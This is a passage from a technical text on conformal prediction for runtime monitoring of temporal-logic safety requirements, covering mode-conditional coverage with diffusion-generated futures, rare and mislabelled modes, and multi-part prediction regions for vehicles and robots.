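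A monitor that uses all of δ for the lower end can do worse. Any number between −6 and 4 is a correct 10 per cent quantile here, so the monitor may return a lower bound of 3 and certify the state. That bound holds for every left turn and every run straight on, but fails for every right turn, the one dangerous mode. Overall coverage is still 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 per cent, exactly the guaranteed level. If right turns made up only 4 per cent of runs, even the two-sided interval would exclude most or all of them and lie entirely above zero.

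Large differences of this kind also occur in real data. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023), Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on 50,000 pictures so that its list of possible labels would contain the true one 90 per cent of the time. The list contained the true label for 89.8 per cent of pictures overall, but for 99.2 per cent of flamingos and only 50.8 per cent of water jugs.

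Monitors with a single bound are still in use. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a case study with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, uses a monitor that takes one quantile of the prediction errors and triggers a safety override when the worst-case robustness is negative. At a crossroads with one forbidden turn, a prediction region wide enough to include that turn would trigger the override on every approach, even when the vehicle was about to go another way.

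### A guarantee for each mode

GenQPM aims for *mode-conditional coverage*. Let M be a function that assigns every complete trajectory to one of G modes, and let I(m, s) be the interval that the monitor returns for mode m in state s. The requirement is

P(ρ ∈ I(m, s), given that M(run) = m) ≥ 1 − δ, for every mode m.

To achieve this, the engineer sorts the calibration runs by mode and computes a separate conformal bound from each group. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. The separate shifts for satisfying and violating runs in the previous section are another example, with runs grouped by the sign of their robustness.

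The proof applies the usual rank argument within each mode. Suppose the new run and K(m) of the calibration runs belong to mode m. Swapping the new run with any of those calibration runs leaves the list of modes unchanged, so the new run is still exchangeable with them given its mode.

This argument doesn't require knowing the mode in advance, so the groups may depend on how the run turns out. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) gives the theorem in this general form and notes that each group may use its own nonconformity score. The theorem against state-conditional coverage doesn't rule out coverage for each mode, because it concerns states that almost never recur in the data, whereas each of a handful of modes should recur many times.

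### Generating futures and sorting them

The monitor needs samples of possible future trajectories to find quantiles for each mode. The LSTMs in the lane-keeping and F-16 experiments forecast a single trajectory. Cairoli and colleagues point out that such a predictor estimates only the expected trajectory, which isn't enough to compute quantiles. The expected trajectory can also be misleading at a crossroads, because the average of a left turn and a right turn is a path straight ahead.

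GenQPM uses a *diffusion model* instead, a kind of neural network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. During training, a program mixes each recorded trajectory x with Gaussian noise ε to get

x(k) = √a(k) · x + √(1 − a(k)) · ε,

where a(k) falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level k rises. The network receives the noisy trajectory, the noise level and the run's starting state, and learns to predict ε by minimizing the squared error. To generate a new trajectory, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps. Different starting noise leads to different futures, so from the same state some samples turn left and others go straight on.

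The full procedure for δ = 0.1 is as follows:

1. Train the diffusion model on the recorded training trajectories.
2. For each calibration run, find its mode m. Generate many futures from its starting state s, keep only those that the classifier M assigns to mode m, and compute their robustness.
3. Take the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles of these values as ℓ(m, s) and u(m, s).
4. Score each recorded run by how far its robustness lies outside this range (negative if inside), as in conformalized quantile regression. For each mode, let τ(m) be the conformal bound on its K(m) scores.
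5. During operation, generate futures from the current state, sort them by mode, and return the interval from ℓ(m, s) − τ(m) to u(m, s) + τ(m) for every mode m.

For the invented crossroads, 500 generated futures might give these results.

| Mode | Futures | Quantiles | Shift τ(m) | Calibrated interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 225 | 4.2 to 7.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 to 8.0 | satisfied |
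| Straight on | 225 | 5.1 to 6.9 | −0.1 | 5.2 to 6.8 | satisfied |
| Right | 50 | −7.9 to −6.1 | 0.6 | −8.5 to −5.5 | violated |

The interval for going straight lies inside the one for turning left, so the three intervals together cover 4.0 + 3.0 = 7.0, about half the single interval's length of 14.56. Each of the three is now enough to reach a definite verdict.

The scores in step 4 compare generated futures with recorded runs, so a diffusion model that imitates the vehicle badly widens the intervals but doesn't invalidate them. When the requirement changes, the engineer can evaluate the new formula on the trajectories already generated and compute new shifts, whereas the quantile networks of the previous section need new training. The diffusion model needs more computation than those networks during operation, because each future takes many passes through the network. Cairoli and colleagues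 note that a graphics processor can generate the futures in parallel, and that the generation time depends on the network's architecture and not on the complexity of the vehicle.

### What the monitor says before the mode is known

The mode depends on the whole trajectory, including the part that hasn't happened yet, so the monitor can't determine it at prediction time. GenQPM therefore returns all G intervals without identifying which one applies. The share of generated futures in each mode estimates how likely that mode is, but no calibration step checks this estimate.

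Someone who wants a single answer can take the union of the intervals, which has marginal coverage 1 − δ. By the law of total probability,

P(ρ ∈ union) = Σ P(M = m) · P(ρ ∈ union, given M = m).

The union contains I(m, s), so each conditional probability on the right is at least P(ρ ∈ I(m, s), given M = m), which is at least 1 − δ. The probabilities of the modes sum to 1, so the whole sum is at least 1 − δ. The paper's derivation reaches the same conclusion but has an equals sign where it replaces the union with the single interval. That sign should be "at least", because the value of ρ for a right turn might fall outside the right-turn interval but inside the left-turn one.

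In the previous section, the union of two rooms' intervals could have coverage as low as 1 − 2δ because both rooms' values mattered in the same run. Here each run has only one mode, so only that mode's interval has to contain the run's value, and the failure probabilities don't add.

A cautious monitor certifies a state only if all the intervals lie above zero. By the union guarantee, at most a fraction δ of runs are both certified and violating. But this monitor never certifies a state at the crossroads while the forbidden turn remains among the modes. An engineer could improve it by adding a second conformal predictor that lists the modes still possible and omits the true one with probability at most δ₁. If the intervals have failure probability δ₂, the union over the listed modes fails only when the list omits the true mode or that mode's interval misses the true value, so its coverage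 is at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. Once the vehicle starts to turn left, "right" would drop off the list and certification would become possible.

Separate intervals are most useful when the vehicle can choose its own mode. Cairoli and colleagues suggest comparing the intervals for several requirements and choosing the mode that does well on most of them. However, a planner that chooses this way may turn left in states where the vehicle used to go straight on, and it would tend to pick the mode whose lower bound is most over-optimistic. As with the F-16 interventions, the combined system needs its own calibration runs.

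### Five tests at a 90 per cent target

Cairoli and colleagues tested GenQPM on five combinations of system and requirement:

- **Signal:** a one-dimensional signal settles at one of three levels, and must eventually reach and keep a value of at least 17.5. There are three modes.
- **No right turn:** a vehicle at a crossroads must keep its horizontal position at or below 37, which rules out turning right. There are three modes.
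- **Distance to the other car:** the same vehicle must stay more than 5 units away from a car that approaches from the right and drives straight across.
- **Several agents:** the vehicle must satisfy both of these requirements and also stay more than 5 units away from a pedestrian, who may or may not cross and whom a tree hides for part of the time.
- **Navigation:** an agent must avoid the walls and four square obstacles in a room. There are four modes, and the agent rarely takes two of them.

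None of the test runs came from a learned controller. The researchers generated the data with MATLAB's probabilistic roadmap library, a path planner that connects random points in free space into a network and searches it for a route. Only the diffusion model and, in one version, the classifier are learned. Learned controllers with several modes exist. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, work with robot controllers that are themselves diffusion models and may carry out the same task in different ways. GenQPM would apply to such a controller without changes, but its published results can't show how predictable the controller's behavior would be.

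For each test, the researchers used 3,000 training trajectories, 600 calibration states and 200 test states, with 300 runs from every calibration and test state. The reference range again contains 90 per cent of the simulated robustness values. The single interval comes from running GenQPM with all trajectories assigned to one mode. "Exact" means the true rule for assigning modes was available, and "learned" means a neural network approximated it. The width for GenQPM is the total length covered by the mode intervals, averaged over states.

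| Test | Reference range | Single interval: width | Single interval: coverage (%) | Exact modes: width | Exact modes: coverage by mode (%) | Learned modes: width | Learned modes: coverage by mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 22.68 | 23.20 | 93.6 | 10.80 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 | 10.82 | 89.9, 90.2, 89.9 |
| No right turn | 15.50 | 15.37 | 92.6 | 7.42 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 | 7.66 | 98.6, 93.6, 95.6 |
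| Distance to the other car | 9.74 | 10.02 | 90.0 | 11.86 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 | 11.92 | 94.2, 87.4, 88.6 |
| Several agents | 15.50 | 15.03 | 91.4 | 8.46 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 | 8.44 | 99.4, 93.3, 96.0 |
| Navigation | 0.93 | 1.09 | 93.5 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 | infinite | 100, 90.7, 90.6, 100 |

Separate intervals cut the width by roughly half in three of the five tests. In these tests, the modes have very different robustness values, and most of the single interval covers the gaps between them. For the signal, the single interval ran from about −15 to 5, which doesn't show which level is safe. With no right turn allowed, GenQPM correctly identified the unsafe mode every time.

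For the distance to the other car, the total width rose by 18 per cent. Some increase is to be expected whenever the modes overlap, because separate intervals save length only through the gaps between them. With exact quantiles, a single interval never reaches beyond the outermost ends of the mode intervals. In every mode, at most 5 per cent of runs lie below the lowest of the modes' 5 per cent quantiles, so at most 5 per cent of all runs do, and the 5 per cent quantile of all runs together can't be any lower. The same argument applies at the upper end. The vehicle satisfied this requirement throughout the test set, so GenQPM could only show that one manoeuvre kept a larger distance than the others. A planner may still find that useful enough to accept the extra width.

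In the test with several agents, the interval for going straight on moved down towards violation because the pedestrian might step into the road. A second diffusion model generated the pedestrian's possible movements. To handle a new agent, Cairoli and colleagues propose adding it to the requirement and recomputing the calibration scores with generated movements for that agent. They don't discuss how this weakens the guarantee. The method compares the vehicle's generated futures with recorded runs, so errors in those futures show up as large scores. But if the calibration runs contain generated pedestrians, no score measures how they differ from real ones, and the guarantee applies only if people walk as the model predicts.

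### Coverage below the target

Cairoli and colleagues write that their intervals always meet the desired coverage in each mode, but their table includes coverages of 86.2, 86.6, 88.0 and 89.4 per cent with exact modes. The theorem guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets, so a shortfall doesn't contradict it, but these shortfalls are large for experiments with 180,000 calibration runs.

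Whether chance can explain these low figures depends, as in the earlier tests with 50 runs per state, on how strongly the runs from one state depend on one another. If the runs were independent and each mode had a third of them, the standard deviation of the measured coverage would be about a quarter of a percentage point, and chance could not plausibly explain even 86.6 per cent. In the worst case, the data are equivalent to only 600 calibration scores and 200 test scores per mode, or fewer for a rare mode, and the standard deviation is about 2.5 points. Then 86.2 and 86.6 per cent are only about one and a half standard deviations too low. The researchers drew 500 calibration states afresh for each test state, but always from the same 600, so this doesn't average out the effect of an unlucky 600.

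The way they measured coverage may also contribute. They computed the share of covered runs at each state and then averaged these shares over the 200 states. If they did the same for each mode, a state with two right turns counted as much as a state with two hundred, while the guarantee gives every run equal weight. Suppose the interval covers 190 of 200 right turns from one state and 5 of 10 from another. Coverage over all right turns is 195 out of 210, or 93 per cent, but the average of the two shares is 72.5 per cent. The generator also provides the fewest samples of a mode in states where that mode is rare, so this average would be biased downwards.

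With no right turn allowed, the coverages of 95 to 99.7 per cent are above target. Ties between scores might explain this, because the requirement depends only on how far to the right the vehicle gets, and runs straight up the same lane may get almost equally far.

### Modes with few recorded runs

Each mode needs at least nine calibration runs of its own to give a finite interval at δ = 0.1. If a mode occurs in one run in a hundred, an engineer has to record about 1,440 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least nine examples.

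Nine or ten runs are enough to give a finite interval, but its coverage is unreliable. Ding and colleagues calculate that with ten examples and a 90 per cent target, the true coverage of a class is below 80 per cent for about 11 per cent of calibration sets. If three modes have ten examples each, there is a 29 per cent chance that at least one has coverage below 80 per cent. With 100 examples, the standard deviation of the true coverage falls to 3 percentage points.

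Their tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show the effect of scarce data. The coverage gap below is the average difference, in percentage points, between a class's coverage and 90 per cent. The set size is the average number of labels in the answer.

| Calibration | Gap, 10 examples per class | Set size | Gap, 50 examples per class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 5.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
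| Each class separately | 7.7 | 354.4 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Similar classes pooled | 4.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

With ten examples per class, separate calibration produced the largest prediction sets and the most uneven coverage, even though it is the only method that guarantees coverage for each class. With 50 examples per class, its coverage was more even than that of joint calibration. Ding and colleagues recommend separate calibration without reservation only when the rarest class has about 100 examples.

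Pooling, the method in the last row, sets aside part of the calibration data to compare the classes. It computes several quantiles of the nonconformity scores for each class, groups classes whose quantiles are similar, and calculates one bound per group from the remaining data. Classes too rare to compare get a bound calculated from all classes together. The coverage guarantee applies to each group as a whole. If the distribution functions of the scores for the classes in a group are never more than ε apart, each class in the group has coverage of at least 1 − δ − ε.

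For a vehicle, pooling would mean sharing the shift τ between modes while each mode keeps its own interval. Left and right turns may be equally hard to predict even if their verdicts are opposite, and the scores measure only how far the robustness lies outside the range predicted for its own mode. A grouping algorithm is of little use with only three or four modes, so the engineer would have to decide beforehand, perhaps because of symmetry, to group left and right turns. The weak point is ε, because estimating it requires many runs of the rare mode, and an engineer who had those runs wouldn't need to pool.

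A less demanding goal is *macro-coverage*, a weighted average of the groups' coverages, with weights that the engineer chooses. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) recommends it for data in which many classes are rare. With three equally weighted modes and a target of 90 per cent, the intervals cannot miss every right turn, because the average would then be at most 67 per cent. The guarantee for any one mode is still weak, because its coverage could be as low as 70 per cent if the other two modes had full coverage.

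No distribution-free bound is possible for a mode that the engineer has never recorded. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates the missing threshold for an image class from the classifier's parameters. Applying the full correction did harm, because one badly wrong estimate is enough to ruin the worst class's coverage, so the method applies only part of it. Nobody has yet shown that a similar method works for vehicle manoeuvres.

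### Modes with few generated futures

GenQPM can also generate too few futures for a rare mode. If a mode has a probability of 1 per cent and the monitor generates 300 futures, about three of them belong to it. The 5 and 95 per cent quantiles of three numbers are the lowest and the highest, and even with a perfect generator, a further run of that mode falls between them only half the time. The shift τ(m) makes up for this on average, but it is the same in every state, whether the mode has three samples there or thirty.

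In about 5 per cent of states, even a perfect generator would produce no future of that mode. The monitor then has no quantiles to shift, so the interval is infinite, which makes the average width over all states infinite too. Cairoli and colleagues conclude from infinite intervals that the diffusion model hasn't captured the mode properly. That may be true in the navigation test, but chance alone could also produce infinite intervals.

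The coverages in that test suggest that the infinite widths had two separate causes. With exact modes, the two rare modes had coverages of 86.2 and 88.0 per cent. Their shifts must have been finite, because an infinite shift makes every interval infinite and coverage 100 per cent. The infinite width therefore came from individual states without suitable futures. With the learned classifier, both rare modes had coverage of exactly 100 per cent, so the shift itself was probably infinite. This happens if the classifier assigns fewer than nine calibration runs to the mode, or if more than a tenth of those runs start from states where no generated future matches. Generating more futures would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

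One remedy is to train the diffusion model with the mode as an extra input, so it can produce any number of right turns on request. Adding a new mode then requires retraining the model. Cairoli and colleagues also suggest *guidance*, which pushes each denoising step towards trajectories of the desired mode and needs no retraining.

Zoellner and colleagues have already used guidance to steer robots. They use a learned model of the robot's surroundings to compute how the robustness of an STL formula would change with the robot's planned actions, and push the denoising in the direction that raises robustness. In a simulated task of moving a can, this reduced violations from over 80 per cent to 4 per cent, and the robot still completed the task every time. A monitor, however, must generate right turns that resemble the vehicle's real ones, and strong guidance might produce only the most typical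 ones. The guarantee still holds as long as the monitor uses the same guidance during calibration and operation, because the shift then compensates for the distortion.

Calibration requires recorded runs, however many futures the diffusion model generates. If generated futures were used instead, the scores would measure how closely the model's predictions match its own output.

### Runs with the wrong label

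The guarantee applies to the modes as the classifier assigns them. It is exact if a "right turn" means any run the classifier labels as one. It does not carry over directly to actual right turns, because the calibration runs have the classifier's labels while the new run has its true mode. Cairoli and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration runs and the new run are then not exchangeable.

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, quantify the effect for classifiers, and the same reasoning works for intervals. Let F be the distribution function of the scores among runs that truly belong to the mode, and F̃ the distribution function among runs labelled as belonging to it. Calibration chooses τ so that F̃(τ) is about 1 − δ, but the true coverage is F(τ), so it differs from the target by F(τ) − F̃(τ), on average over calibration sets.

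In the invented crossroads example, suppose that 5 per cent of the calibration runs labelled "right" actually went straight on. Their robustness is about 6, and the predicted range for right turns ends at −6.1, so their scores are about 12 and take up the top 5 per cent of the ranks. The bound then covers 90 of the 95 per cent that did turn right, or 94.7 per cent of them, so the interval is a little too wide. If 15 per cent carry the wrong label, the 90 per cent quantile falls among the wrongly labelled runs. The shift rises to about 12, and the interval for right turns widens to run from about −20 to 6. It now contains zero, so the monitor cannot give the verdict that separate intervals were supposed to provide.

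Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose the classifier overlooks right turns that begin unusually late, which make up a tenth of all right turns and are the hardest to predict. Calibration then uses only the easier right turns, and the resulting interval covers 90 per cent of those. If the interval misses all the late ones, coverage among true right turns is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent.

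*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that wrong labels usually make conformal prediction conservative, and that the exceptions involve adversarial noise. The late turns are an exception without an adversary. Such an exception arises if the classifier and the predictor do badly on the same runs, which is quite likely when both are neural networks trained on the same trajectories. Sesia and colleagues' method corrects the bound, but it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so it does not cover this case.

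In GenQPM's tests, learned modes changed coverage by at most about two percentage points, except for the two rare modes in the navigation test. The researchers trained the classifier on 3,000 correctly labelled trajectories, and only the navigation test had rare modes. When the labels themselves are doubtful, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers another option. It allows fractional membership, so a run might count as 70 per cent straight on and 30 per cent left, and it aims for coverage in each group with runs weighted by their membership. This would suit a vehicle that drifts left without quite turning, though the method has no published test on STL monitoring.

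### Sorting finished runs by formula

The closest later work is *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also published this month. It learns STL formulas that distinguish several known kinds of recorded trajectories, rather than monitoring a system. In a set of ship movements, for example, one formula requires vessels that turn back to the open sea to stay in a certain region late in the recording.

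Each class has a list of formulas that its trajectories should satisfy or violate. The nonconformity score of a trajectory for a class adds up the robustness on the wrong side of zero, so it is zero when the trajectory satisfies or violates every formula as required. The method calibrates this score separately for each class and returns every class the trajectory might belong to. The table gives the lowest coverage of any class at a target of 0.90.

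| Data | Classes | Calibration runs | Calibrated together | Calibrated by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 3 | 249 | 0.794 | about 0.92 |
| Synthetic trajectories | 7 | 2,184 | 0.460 | 0.872 |
| Robot arm tasks | 12 | 456 | 0.750 | 0.870 |

Joint calibration covered less than half the trajectories in one synthetic class. Separate calibration corrected most of the undercoverage and made the answers only slightly larger. For the robot arm, the average answer grew from 1.13 to 1.25 classes. Some shortfalls remained, which is unsurprising with an average of 38 calibration runs for each robot task.

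The method guarantees only that the answer includes the true class, so a trajectory may violate the formulas of its own class. For one robot task, no test trajectory satisfied the learned formula, yet the classifier recognized 71 per cent of them because the formulas of the other tasks fitted even worse. The method could replace GenQPM's classifier and sort recorded and generated runs by rules that an engineer can read. But it needs the finished trajectory, so it can't predict which way a vehicle at the crossroads will go.

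## Several possible futures: state prediction regions in separate pieces

GenQPM gives each manoeuvre its own robustness interval. An engineer can instead split the region of predicted states into pieces. One calibration then still works for every formula about those states, which is the main advantage of the indirect method used for the F-16.

Suppose a robot passes an obstacle of radius 1 metre on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half. When it is level with the obstacle, it is always within 0.5 metres of one of two points, 3 metres to the left and right of the obstacle's centre. A forecast of the average path goes through the obstacle. For a small δ, a ball around this forecast needs a radius of nearly 3.5 metres to reach both paths. The ball covers the obstacle, so the worst-case robustness of "at least 1 metre from the centre" is −1, and the monitor never certifies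 a run, even though no run comes closer to the centre than 2.5 metres. Two balls of radius 0.5 metres, one around each point, give a worst-case robustness of 1.5. Their total area is 1.6 square metres, compared with about 38 for the single ball.

If the predictor always forecast the left path, a single ball would do no better, because it would need a radius of about 6 metres to reach the right path.

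### Fitting shapes to the prediction errors

Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, keep an ordinary predictor that forecasts one trajectory, and look for the pieces in its errors. They work with the residual z = y − ŷ, the actual state minus the predicted one, which has a direction as well as a length. They divide the calibration runs into two parts and proceed as follows for each future step:

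1. **Density estimate.** Place a bell curve on each residual from the first part and average the curves. Divide the space of residuals into grid cells, and keep the densest cells until they hold at least 1 − δ of the estimated probability.
2. **Clustering.** Find the local peaks of the density with the mean-shift algorithm, and assign each of these cells to its nearest peak. The engineer doesn't have to choose the number of clusters.
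3. **Fitted shapes.** Around each cluster, fit the smallest ellipsoid, box or convex hull that contains all its cells. Each shape k has a function f(k, z) that is at most zero inside the shape and positive outside.
4. **Calibration.** Score each residual in the second part by R = min over k of α(k)·f(k, z), where the positive weights α(k), computed from the first part, put the functions on a common scale. Let C be the usual conformal bound on these scores. The region consists of every state y for which f(k, y − ŷ) ≤ C/α(k) for at least one k.

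The score uses a minimum because the true state has to lie in only one of the pieces. If the robot's predictor always forecasts the left path, the sideways residuals lie near 0 and 6, and the fitted intervals might be [−0.5, 0.5] and [5.5, 6.5]. A residual of 6.7 is 6.2 outside the first interval and 0.2 outside the second, so with equal weights its score is 0.2. If C is 0.1, both intervals grow by 0.1 at each end.

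The first three steps involve approximations that affect only the size and shape of the region. For example, bell curves that are too wide blur two clusters into one. A fine grid requires much more computation as the number of dimensions grows, since 100 cells per axis means 10,000 cells for two state variables and 100 million for four. Once the engineer has fixed the shapes and weights, the new run is exchangeable with the runs in the second part, so the rank argument applies as usual.

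Tumu and colleagues rescale the score at each future step and take the largest, as in the single-score version of the F-16 method, so the guarantee covers all the steps together.

Coverage is marginal, so it can be much lower for one manoeuvre than for the others. With δ = 0.1, a manoeuvre that makes up 5 per cent of runs might get no shape, because the densest 90 per cent of the distribution can leave it out.

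The pieces also keep the same position relative to the forecast in every run. If the calibration runs come from a crossroads, the region includes a left turn even when the car has already begun to turn right. If cars approach from different directions, the residuals must be measured along each car's own axes. Otherwise, a left turn from the south and one from the east would form separate clusters.

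### How much smaller the regions are

Tumu and colleagues tested the method with a target coverage of 90 per cent on two simulated systems, neither of which had a learned controller. In the F-16 test, an LSTM forecast the aircraft's altitude and pitch angle for the next 2.5 seconds. The researchers used 627 runs to fit the shapes, 627 to calibrate and 646 to test. The regions were 31.7 to 60.9 per cent smaller than a ball-shaped region, depending on the type of shape. The researchers attribute this to the different units of altitude and angle, which a ball treats alike, so the result isn't evidence for using separate pieces.

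The second test does have several modes. A car drives straight for half a second, then goes straight on, turns left or turns right with equal probability. The predictor is a simple formula that assumes a constant speed and turning rate. It makes its forecast at the end of the straight stretch, so it predicts "straight on" in every run, and the two turns appear as separate clusters of errors. With about 3,333 runs each for fitting, calibration and testing, the regions for the car's position 5 seconds ahead compared with a circle as follows:

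| Shape | Reduction in area |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 68.9% |
| Ellipsoid | 66.9% |
| Box | 59.4% |

Average coverage was close to 90 per cent for all three. The researchers also computed a joint region for five of the 50 forecast steps, which was 68.2 per cent smaller than the region from the optimized weights of Cleaveland and colleagues, whose method gives a single ball per step. Fitting took 28 seconds, but an engineer does this only once, before the car is in use. Checking whether states lay in the region took 0.008 seconds.

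These savings depend on how far apart the manoeuvres end up relative to the variation within each one. The three manoeuvres were equally common, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones.

### Regions around sampled futures

When a predictor generates several possible futures from the current situation, the pieces of the prediction region can move as the situation changes. *Probabilistic conformal prediction* draws a number of samples from such a predictor and scores each calibration case by the distance from the true outcome to the nearest sample. The region is the union of balls with the calibrated radius, one around each sample. If the engineer draws the same number of samples for every run, each run and its samples form one exchangeable data point.

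Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Forking Uncertainties*, similarly build prediction sets from several sampled trajectories. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction Intervals Over Trajectory Ensembles* (2025) describes their score as an extension of probabilistic conformal prediction to multi-step forecasts.

The radius depends on the number of samples. Suppose a perfect generator sends each sampled robot left or right around the obstacle with equal probability. With four samples, all of them take the opposite side from the real robot in 1/2⁴ = 6.25 per cent of runs. This is more than δ = 0.05, so with a large calibration set the radius grows to nearly 6 metres and the balls cover the obstacle again. With five samples, this happens in only 3.1 per cent of runs, and the radius can stay below a metre. If the robot takes a particular path in a tenth of its runs, the generator needs seven samples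 to keep the runs in which the robot takes that path but no sample does below 5 per cent of the total.

Zecchin and colleagues also allow guarantees other than coverage, using *conformal risk control*. This method bounds the average of a loss, such as the share of future steps at which the true state lies outside the region. If the loss never exceeds 1 and cannot rise as the region grows, the engineer chooses the smallest region for which

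(total loss on the K calibration runs + 1) / (K + 1) ≤ δ.

This is the usual conformal rule when the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Other losses may be unsuitable for temporal logic. For example, if the region is allowed to miss 5 per cent of steps on average, it could miss one of ten steps in half of all runs, and one missed step is enough to violate "always". An engineer who wants a lower bound on robustness should therefore count the whole run as a miss if any of its states lies outside the region.

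The published tests of this method are in wireless networking. In one test (King's College London, 2023), the task was to forecast the strength of a radio channel and set the transmission power accordingly. Power control based on several sampled futures achieved a higher communication rate than control based on a single forecast trajectory. No one has tested whether vehicles would benefit as much.

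### From a region to a bound on robustness

The indirect method needs only one change to work with a multi-part region. At each future step, the worst case of a predicate becomes the smallest of its minimums over the separate pieces. If the pieces and the predicate function are convex, this takes one small optimization per piece. Density-based regions without fitted shapes can have any outline, which makes these minimums hard to compute. This is one reason Tumu and colleagues require convex pieces. The rest of the calculation and its guarantee are the same as with a single ball.

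The wording of a formula can greatly change its computed worst case. Let y be the robot's sideways position, so that the pieces are [−3.5, −2.5] and [2.5, 3.5]. The single predicate |y| ≥ 1 has a worst case of 1.5. An engineer might instead write the equivalent formula "y ≤ −1 or y ≥ 1". The worst case of y ≤ −1 is −4.5, in the right-hand piece, and the worst case of y ≥ 1 is also −4.5, in the left-hand piece. The rule for "or" takes the larger of the two values, which is still −4.5, so the formula loses the benefit of separate pieces.

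### Runs that jump between pieces

Taking the worst piece at each step separately also allows runs that jump from one path to the other. This is harmless for "always" applied to a single predicate, because the order of the minimums doesn't change the lowest value over all steps and pieces. It can be very conservative for "eventually".

Suppose the robot must visit a checkpoint behind the obstacle at step 3 or step 4. On the shorter left path, it is there at step 3 and has left by step 4. On the right path, it arrives at step 4. The table gives invented worst-case values for "at the checkpoint".

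| | Step 3 | Step 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left path | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Right path | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Worse piece at each step | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The robot visits the checkpoint on both paths, with a robustness of at least 0.3. The step-by-step calculation gives −1.2, which corresponds to a robot that is on the right path at step 3 and the left path at step 4. No real run crosses the obstacle like this. The bound is still valid, since adding impossible runs can only lower it, but the monitor fails to certify runs that are safe.

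It would be tempting to evaluate the formula separately on each path and report the lower result, 0.3. The calibration of Tumu and colleagues doesn't justify this, because their score is

R = max over τ of min over k (weighted distance from piece k at step τ).

A run has a low score if it is close to some piece at every step, even if the piece changes from one step to the next. With three pieces at each of five steps, the region allows 3⁵ = 243 sequences of pieces, although the car has only three manoeuvres.

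The remedy is to swap the maximum and the minimum:

R = min over k of max over τ (weighted distance from piece k at step τ).

This score is at most C only if the run stays close to the same path k throughout. The conformal bound guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the whole run lies in one of the tubes formed by linking the pieces over time. The engineer can evaluate the formula on each tube and take the lowest result. Evaluating the tubes separately also solves the problem with "or", since each tube passes the obstacle on only one side.

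With the same pieces and weights, the new score is never smaller than the old one, so the tubes may need a larger C. The tubes also require pieces that match across steps. Tumu and colleagues cluster the residuals separately at each step, and may find one cluster early on, when the manoeuvres still look alike, and three later. An engineer could instead cluster whole trajectories or build each tube around one sampled future. GenQPM avoids this problem because it computes robustness on whole generated runs.

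### Weighted futures without calibration

Some predictors attach a probability to each future. *Multimodal Model Predictive Runtime Verification for Safety of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Aurandt, Jones and colleagues, uses such forecasts directly. Its monitor takes several predicted futures with the same observed past and evaluates them in its own temporal logic, predictive mission-time linear temporal logic (PMLTL). PMLTL has true-or-false propositions, bounded time intervals and an extra operator that requires a minimum probability. In one case study, two vehicles must stay more than 1.7 metres apart for the next 3 seconds with a probability of at least 0.9. The engineer also sets a deadline for each verdict, early enough to brake, and the monitor uses forecasts only for what it hasn't observed by then.

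The method has no conformal guarantee. It uses no calibration set, and its correctness theorem proves only that the algorithm evaluates the formula correctly on the forecasts it receives. Aurandt and colleagues write that a verdict is "only as accurate as the prediction" and list conformal prediction as future work.

Their own data show why calibration would help. They compared six neural predictors on Argoverse, a collection of recorded traffic scenes, and each predictor forecast six possible futures per vehicle. In 12.5 to 16.2 per cent of cases, depending on the predictor, none of the six forecasts ended within 2 metres of the vehicle's actual position after 3 seconds. Balls around the six endpoints would therefore need a radius of more than 2 metres for 90 per cent coverage, and that radius is larger than the required distance between the vehicles.

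Slow prediction is another obstacle, and it would affect calibrated methods that use the same predictors. On a small onboard computer, none of the six networks could forecast the movements of 16 vehicles within the required 100 milliseconds. A simpler predictor sampled random steering and speed commands for one opponent in a simulated race, and it generated 216 futures fast enough for a 50-millisecond control loop.

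PMLTL also mixes different futures. It calculates the probability of "always" by multiplying the probabilities at the individual steps, as if they were independent. In an example by Aurandt and colleagues, a proposition has probability 0.10 at one step and 0.80 at the next, so "always" over both steps gets 0.08. But neither of the two predicted futures satisfies the formula, because one violates the proposition at the first step and the other at the second.

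The mixing can also overestimate safety. Suppose a vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of taking an exit where it can stop safely, and "able to stop safely" is true at all 31 steps of that future and at no step of the others. The probability of "eventually able to stop safely" is 0.1, but PMLTL gives 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 0.96. For "always", the error is an underestimate. If a future with probability 0.97 is safe at all 31 steps and the rest are unsafe throughout, the product is 0.97³¹, or about 0.39. Adding up the probabilities of the whole futures that satisfy the formula gives 0, 0.1 and 0.97 in the three examples, although these figures are only as reliable as the predictor's probabilities.

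## A robot arm under changed conditions: allowing for a bounded distribution shift

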